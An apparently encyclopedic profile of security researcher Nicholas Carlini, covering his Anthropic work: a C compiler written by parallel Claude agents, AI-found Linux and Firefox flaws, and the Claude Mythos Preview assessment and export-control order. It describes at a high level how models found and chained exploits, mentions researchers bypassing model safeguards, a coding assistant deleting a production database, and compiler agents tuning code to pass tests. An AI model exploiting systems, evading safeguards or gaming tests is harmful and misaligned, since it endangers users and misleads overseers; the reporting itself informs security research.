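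Carlini's complaint was also narrower than some of the criticism that followed. He accepted that companies keep their methods for training better models to themselves, but he objected to treating safety as a competitive advantage, since everyone needs it and nobody yet knows how to achieve it. On this view, DeepMind could reasonably keep secret how it builds Gemini, its family of language models, but would be wrong to hold back a paper about a weakness that other companies' models might share. By contrast, Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, feared that DeepMind would no longer readily release projects like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures.

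### Anthropic, a nonprofit or a university

Carlini spent several months choosing what to do next. He had an offer from Anthropic and a plan for a new security nonprofit, with several potential funders and much of the logistics worked out. He also briefly considered applying for a university post.

He chose Anthropic mainly for the influence it offered. He studies the security of large models, and at a company that trains them he could affect a model's design before anyone used it. He also thought he was better at doing technical work than at advising other people on theirs. He wrote that his papers are compelling largely because he implements things well, whereas a nonprofit or a professorship would call for many skills he did not feel he had. Anthropic was also the easiest choice to undo. If it went badly, he could leave after two months without burdening anyone else, but he would feel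 obliged to stay at a nonprofit or a university for at least two or three years to avoid wasting donors' money or other people's time.

Carlini himself raised the objection that he was leaving one large AI company over its publication rules and joining another. Anthropic competes with Google, so similar commercial pressures could arise there. He answered that a company has no wants of its own, so what matters is what its people want and what its procedures make easy or hard. He had spent more than twenty hours talking to Anthropic staff, from the co-founders to junior researchers, and they consistently told him they wanted to improve safety across the whole field. As far as he could tell, they also shared his philosophy of publishing security research.

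Carlini treated his conversations with Anthropic, then a prospective employer, as limited evidence. He admitted that he had received special treatment and did not know whether another researcher could get the same assurances. He did not describe what those assurances were. When an imagined reader asked whether he trusted Anthropic completely, he answered "Absolutely not" and added, "Never trust a company completely". He also acknowledged that being able to leave an otherwise excellent job over something he found "mildly annoying" is a privilege, and he thought people who have that privilege have a responsibility to use it.

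Carlini committed to only one year at Anthropic because he thought the future was changing too fast to realistically promise more. After that he might stay, do independent research or join a university. He did not expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, within two to three years. But he had "large error bars", and wrote that if it looked possible a year later, he should probably rethink the whole decision.

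### Views on the future of language models

Eight days after the letter, and a few days before starting at Anthropic, Carlini explained these error bars at length in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025). He wrote that he would not be surprised if language models were better than human experts at most or all economically useful intellectual work within three to five years, or if the models of 2030 were only cheaper and somewhat better than those of 2025. He expected something in between, but thought it a mistake to rule out either extreme.

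Carlini cited his own past misjudgment of language models as a reason for humility. From about 2018 to 2021 he had regarded them as enjoyable toys with no practical use, and he held this view even after GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, two much larger successors to models like GPT-2. He had thought that a system trained only to predict the next token would never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs or form any internal picture of the world. Using the models changed his mind. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison quotes his August 2024 estimate that they made him at least 50% faster at writing code. Carlini had also built a set of nearly 100 automated tests from tasks he had given the models in his own work.

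Much of the essay is about whether language models have a fundamental limit. The laws of physics explain why neither a taller tower nor a hot air balloon will reach the moon. Carlini knew of no such law for language models, only of proposed limits that models had then begun to pass. OpenAI's o3 had solved puzzles in the ARC-AGI test from fewer than four examples each, at great expense, though some people had held that a model could not learn a new task from a few examples. Models trained only on the chess games of weak players had played better than any game they had seen, though others had held that a model could not surpass its training data. Some also argued that a model cannot reason beyond a certain number of steps because it does a fixed amount of computation for each token, but that matters less once a model can write out its intermediate steps over thousands of tokens.

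His main argument for rapid progress was that models had started to help improve their successors. The Chinese company DeepSeek had made its R1 model by giving an earlier one hard problems and training it to do more of whatever had led to correct answers. Carlini said he would become much more sceptical of rapid progress if a year or two passed without a paper or product showing how to train the next generation of models on the outputs of the current one.

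To explain how AI progress might plateau, he compared AI with the American space programme. NASA received 0.1% of the federal budget in 1958. By Carlini's figures, that share grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four. It then halved within five years and never recovered, though an observer in the mid-1960s might have expected bases on the moon. Spending on language models had grown even faster, from tens of thousands of dollars for GPT-2 in 2019 to tens of millions for the largest training runs five years later, and investors could similarly lose patience. He thought OpenAI's newly released GPT-4.5 was only slightly better than GPT-4 on almost every test.

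Carlini still believed that something fundamental would stop exponential growth, but wrote that he had "no earthly idea" what it would be and no evidence that it existed. The comparison with NASA supports this belief less than it may seem to, because it concerns money and shows how progress might stop even if the technology has no limit.

Carlini gave less weight to the complaint that language models make things up, although he had an example on his own website. In the winter of 2024-25 he let a series of language models write his home page. For the version of 26 December 2024, Carlini (2024) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet only his name and a request for a biographical web page. He published the result unchanged, apart from red boxes warning that the content was "almost certainly inaccurate, misleading, or both". The page listed a real paper, from 2018, on fooling speech recognisers.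 But the biographies in the series also contained false claims, including that he had been an undergraduate at MIT, when he took both his degrees at Berkeley.

In the March essay he argued that such errors do not make models useless, because people already know that what they read on the internet may be wrong, and in programming they can often run the code to check. He worried more about a model that made things up so rarely that companies put it in charge of important decisions, until one mistake caused a catastrophe. The biographies show why rare errors are hard to guard against. Carlini could spot the wrong university at once, but a stranger would have had no reason to doubt a page that also mentioned a genuine paper.

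### From forecasts to harms

In *Are large language models worth it?* (2025), an extended version of his October keynote at the Conference on Language Models, Carlini turned to the question of whether researchers should be building these models at all, given the harm they do and might do. His forecast had hardly changed. He still could not say whether progress would stall or whether models would soon be able to do almost anything, but he found the pace remarkable. The best score on a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions had risen from 55% to 92% in about a year. He warned against reading this as general graduate-level expertise, since the questions cover three sciences, are all in English and were written to test people.

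The harms he discussed range from higher electricity bills near data centres to human extinction. Some had already happened. Parents had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son to kill himself, and a coding assistant had deleted a company's production database. Others were partly or wholly in the future, such as mass surveillance, help with biological weapons, and malware that reads a victim's files to find material for blackmail. Carlini mostly disagreed with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone, but he told the audience to answer its arguments instead of dismissing them as science fiction.

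Researchers who study present harms often regard speculative harms as a distraction, and Carlini spent part of the talk arguing against this. He compared the two camps to protesters outside a coal power station, some of whom object to the soot on their houses and others to climate change. Both groups are right, and they want much the same thing. He added that a researcher suited to one problem would not necessarily do good work on the other, and that for now progress on either kind of harm tends to help with both. He conceded that this could change. For instance, a government that monitored every computer chip to prevent a catastrophe would greatly damage privacy.

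He hoped to persuade the researchers who were making models more capable. By his count, about 80% of that year's conference papers were about improving language models, and between 10% and 20% related to safety. When he had made a similar appeal at CRYPTO two months earlier, a cryptographer replied that cryptographers had not created the problem and that he just wanted to work on his proofs. Carlini admitted he had no great answer, but told the language-model researchers that they did not have that excuse.

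His own work had already shifted. Two or three years earlier he had spent almost all his time on adversarial examples, poisoned data, model stealing and similar problems. Now he spent about half of it on risks he would once have called science fiction, including automated hacking and attempts to get a model's help with biological weapons. He did not regret the years on image classifiers, but he doubted that anyone really cared whether an attacker could make one mistake a cat for guacamole. Those years had also left him pessimistic about defences. Willison quoted him in September 2024 telling people trying to make language models refuse dangerous requests that his own field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very little progress on one small problem, and that they had "a harder problem and maybe less time."

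### After the first year

The year ended in March 2026, and Carlini stayed at Anthropic. That month, in Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (2026), he discussed his work there using models to find software flaws, and said he saw "no immediate end in sight" to the models' improvement over the next six to twelve months. This forecast is firmer than anything in the two essays, but it covers a much shorter period and does not mention general intelligence. On 24 April, Risky Business' *Feature Interview* (2026) introduced him as Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini, and in June Willison noted a report that he was among the Anthropic staff due to meet the US Commerce Department.

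Carlini does not appear to have given a public reason for staying, or to have published the review he had promised himself. He came closest in the November essay, four months before the year was up, where he answered the question in its title with "I don't know." He wrote that he would not be working at Anthropic if he thought language models were definitely bad for society on balance, and that he worked on them because there was a really good chance they could change it for the better. He also noted that he stood to gain financially if the models succeeded.

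## Anthropic since 2025: AI that finds software flaws, the Mythos decision and the current role

At Anthropic, Carlini returned to the subject of his first Berkeley papers, flaws in ordinary software, but now had language models do most of the searching. His best-known results appeared in early 2026, around the time his one-year commitment ended.

### A C compiler written by 16 copies of Claude

In February 2026, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described an experiment to test how much programming a group of language models could do without supervision. Carlini asked 16 copies of Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler from scratch. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor. This one had to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

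Each copy, or agent, worked in its own isolated environment and sent finished changes to a shared repository. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file that named it. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another. When an agent finished, a loop started a fresh one. No agent managed the others. Most took the next obvious problem, while a few had ongoing jobs such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

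Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, because the agents would work towards whatever passed them, and a faulty test would lead them to solve the wrong problem. He also had to design the tests for a language model. They printed only a few lines, because useless output fills up the limited text a model can take into account. A fast mode ran a sample of 1% or 10% of the tests, because Claude cannot tell the time and would otherwise run them for hours.

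The kernel was harder to divide up than the test suites. A test suite contains hundreds of separate failures, and each agent can take one. Compiling the kernel is a single task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established C compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, while Claude's compiler handled the rest. If the kernel ran, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the test program moved some of those files to GCC and tried again, which narrowed the search. With different random selections, the agents could work on different bugs at once.

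The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families. It also compiled large programs such as the database SQLite and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had written a compiler that passed large test suites but could not build any large real-world project.

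The compiler's code was less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. On ordinary PC processors, one early stage of starting Linux must fit in 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60, so GCC compiled that stage instead, which Carlini called cheating. He tried hard to fix several of these problems but did not fully succeed, because new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

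Chris Lattner, who built the widely used C compiler Clang, studied the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) called the compiler real progress and "a competent textbook implementation", the sort of thing a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. He found the overall structure sound from the first major change onwards but saw nothing new in it. Some design choices seemed aimed at passing the tests instead of handling C in general. He expected the compiler to do badly on programs outside its tests, and its public list of bugs appeared to confirm this. The 99% pass rate is therefore weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar programs, much as a defence's success against known attacks is weak evidence that it will stop new ones.

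They also differed over the term "clean-room", which normally means the programmers have not seen the code they are imitating. Carlini used it because the agents had no internet access. Lattner replied that the code of GCC and of LLVM, another compiler project, was clearly in Claude's training data, and that Claude had in effect translated large parts of it. He did not object, since he had learned from GCC himself, but it means the experiment mainly tested whether a model could combine known techniques on a large scale.

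Carlini wrote that the result excited him and left him uneasy. He had once worked in penetration testing, attacking companies' products to find their flaws, and he worried about programmers releasing software that no person had checked.

### Flaws in Linux, Ghost and Firefox

Lattner thought AI systems did best where success is easy to measure, and many software flaws meet that condition. If a model predicts that a certain input will crash a program, a researcher can run the program on that input to check. Carlini presented his results in "Black-hat LLMs", a talk at the [un]prompted security conference in San Francisco in early March 2026. He had asked Claude to look for flaws in the Linux kernel one source file at a time, with almost no other guidance.

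Lynch (2026), in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, quotes Carlini as saying he now had several serious kernel flaws that let an attacker on another computer overwrite part of the kernel's memory. "I have never found one of these in my life before," he told the audience. One had been in the kernel's file-sharing code since 2003. Carlini also showed a flaw in Ghost, a popular website publishing system that had no critical vulnerability on record. The model had found the flaw and written a working attack that extracted administrators' keys, and Carlini had written none of the attack code.

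Lynch counted five Linux flaws that Carlini had fixed or reported, and fixes for all five are now in the stable kernel, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026). Carlini had several hundred more crashes, which are only possible vulnerabilities until somebody checks them. He had not had time to do so, and he refused to send the maintainers "potential slop".

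Other evidence suggests that most of the models' findings were real. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had sent Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, and that all of them were genuine. Carlini had reported more than 500 validated high-severity flaws found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier blog post, although a reader discussing Lynch's article complained that the post did not make clear which projects they were in.

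Linux maintainers who receive such reports had also noticed a change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, said that "the world switched" within about a month, from obviously poor AI-written reports to real ones. His colleague Willy Tarreau said the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day, most of them correct. Both remarks, collected by InfoQ, concern reports from everyone, not only Anthropic. They are good evidence that AI tools in general had improved, but they do not confirm Carlini's own figures.

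The talk showed Opus 4.6, though some accounts say it showed Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model that Anthropic announced a month later. Lynch names Opus 4.6, and the same model appears in the notes to Carlini's April interview with Risky Business, which place the announcement of Mythos a few weeks after the talk. Mythos had become available inside Anthropic only on 24 February, according to a comment on *joanv's Shortform*, a discussion thread on an AI forum.

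When Carlini tried to repeat the results with models released six to eight months earlier, they found only a small fraction of the flaws. He told the conference that current models were already better than he was at finding vulnerabilities and might surpass most professionals within a year. He predicted that in about a year a model running on a laptop would match the best models available when he spoke. If so, a company that restricted its model would give defenders only a little extra time. He asked security researchers to help within months, at Anthropic, its competitors or anywhere else.

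### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

The public first learned of Mythos through an accidental data leak. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported the leak on 26 March, along with Anthropic's confirmation that it was testing the model. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and published the technical assessment the same day. Carlini is the assessment's first author, and his co-authors include Milad Nasr and Andreas Terzis, with whom he had also written papers at Google.

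Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos could find and exploit zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, in every major operating system and web browser. They tested it on zero-days because it might have memorised known flaws from its training data. Existing benchmarks had also become largely too easy for it.

The procedure resembled the one in the March talk. The model first rated each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then examined the files, starting with the highest-rated. They read the code, ran the program to test for suspected flaws, and wrote a report if they found something. Another copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

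The oldest flaw was 27 years old and allowed an attacker to crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos found it during about a thousand runs, which together cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but the researchers warned that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. In FFmpeg, a heavily tested program for processing video, Mythos found a flaw that people and automated tools had missed for 16 years. The flaw was not critical, and the researchers thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

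Mythos improved most at turning flaws into attacks. In one test, Opus 4.6 and Mythos tried to exploit flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had already fixed. In another, each model tried each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source programs once, and the researchers graded the worst crash on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does.

| Result | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
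|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits, in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Crashes at levels 1 and 2 | 150–175 at level 1, about 100 at level 2 | 595 in total |
| Crashes at levels 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| Complete control, level 5 | 0 | 10 |

Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos for a serious exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one the next morning. The model also built an attack that let a stranger without an account take full control of FreeBSD, another operating system. The attack used return-oriented programming. Carlini and Wagner had broken defences against this technique by hand in 2014. Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically for such work, and the researchers attributed the ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently.

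### How far the findings can be trusted

Most of the flaws in the assessment involve errors in how a program uses memory. Standard software can detect these errors reliably, so false alarms are rare, but it cannot measure how serious a flaw is. Anthropic hired professional security contractors to judge severity. Their ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed and were within one level of it in 98%.

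Carlini and colleagues estimated that, if this agreement held for the remaining reports, Mythos had found more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. They extrapolated from a small sample of 198 reports and did not say whether they had chosen it at random. Outsiders could not check the rest, because maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities and publishing the others would have helped attackers. For some of these, the researchers published a hash, a short code that is computed from a document but does not reveal its contents. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, so that anyone could then check it against its hash. A match can show that Anthropic already had that particular finding in April, but not that the thousands of others were as serious as it believed.

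Critics focused on this secrecy. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus guessed that the danger was "probably not as bad as they say", citing the AI and security expert Heidy Khlaaf. A friend of his in cybersecurity thought it "smells overhyped", since Anthropic was praising a model that others could not evaluate. In July a technology insider called the warnings a hype machine meant to help Anthropic corner the market, according to the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026). Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model seem powerful, but this does not show whether the results are false.

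Outside tests are more informative. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on hacking puzzles and simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos did better than any earlier model but could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

Anthropic's own figures show a clearer jump in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Opus 4.6 was already finding real flaws in Linux and Firefox, but it almost never turned the Firefox flaws into working attacks. On 22 May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) said in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, which Carlini co-wrote, that the ability to build attacks had concerned them most in their tests. Mythos could turn individual flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine those into a complete one. The case for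 caution therefore rests mainly on the exploits, and less on the thousands of unpublished flaws.

### The release decision and the export-control order

Carlini first tried Mythos in February, when Anthropic made it available for internal review. A Bloomberg article quoted in OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild* reported that he was staggered by what it could do, and that Anthropic's experts warned it could hack the systems that underlie most modern computing.

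In April Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release and offered it to selected companies and open-source developers through a programme called Project Glasswing. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the company expected other developers, some of them less careful, to have similar models soon, and wanted defenders to start using Mythos before then. Anthropic warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could otherwise be severe.

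In the assessment, Carlini and colleagues based their argument for a limited release on the history of fuzzers, tools that feed programs huge numbers of random inputs to make them crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security experts had feared, but later became a standard tool for defenders. Carlini and colleagues expected language models to follow the same course, because developers would eventually use them to fix flaws before releasing their code. Until then, attackers might have the advantage, especially if AI companies were careless about releasing models. The comparison does not show how long that dangerous period will last. Anthropic's backlog of unfixed flaws suggests that finding flaws had become much quicker than fixing them.

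On 9 June Anthropic released two successors, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for a smaller group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later, according to UPI's *Anthropic employees in D.C. to meet with White House officials*, the US government ordered the company to suspend access "by any foreign national", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic took both models offline for everyone.

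Press accounts give different reasons for the order, though both could be true. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed a model's safeguards, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). Two days later, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) mentioned suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5.

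Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had read the White House's report on the safeguards at Anthropic's request, without pay. She told The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison (2026), that Fable had refused to review deliberately insecure code for security problems but agreed to fix it. In her view, this was "the model working as intended". The disagreement is hard to settle because a model must find a flaw before it can repair it. Carlini had described the same dilemma in the March talk. Weak safeguards stop only honest users, since attackers get round them, while strong ones also hinder defenders.

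The order also reflected a wider change in policy. The Trump administration had long left AI companies largely alone, but the arrival of Mythos "changed all of those conversations", the Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar said in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. An executive order had recently given national security officials a much larger role in examining models before release. Anthropic was also in a separate dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (2026).

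According to an Axios report discussed by Willison (2026), Carlini was due to meet Commerce Department officials in Washington on 15 June, alongside Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, and Logan Graham, who leads its Frontier Red Team. Axios said one possible resolution was to ensure that nobody could bypass the models' safeguards. Carlini's own research gave little reason to think Anthropic could promise that. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), which he wrote with colleagues, extended his earlier work on image classifiers by using adaptive attacks to break defences for language models. The government later lifted the order. What Carlini told the officials, and whether it influenced them, is not public.

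### Current role

The latest dated evidence of Carlini's work at Anthropic is from June 2026. It consists of the Washington trip and the programme of a Stanford (2026) security conference, which lists him as chair of a session on automatic vulnerability detection late that month. Nicolas Papernot, whose defensive distillation Carlini had broken ten years earlier, gave a keynote there on computer worms that use AI agents to adapt.

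His title is research scientist, but sources place him on different teams. The February compiler post calls him a researcher on the Safeguards team, which works to prevent misuse of Anthropic's models. The Mythos assessment appeared under the name of the Frontier Red Team, which, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, tests what the models can do in cybersecurity and other areas of national security. He may have moved between the teams or worked with both. A June 2026 copy of his personal home page still listed Google DeepMind as his employer, more than a year after he had left.

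Carlini also mentors in MATS, a programme that pairs people entering AI safety research with established researchers. On his mentor page, he describes his work as studying "what bad things you could do with, or do to, language models".
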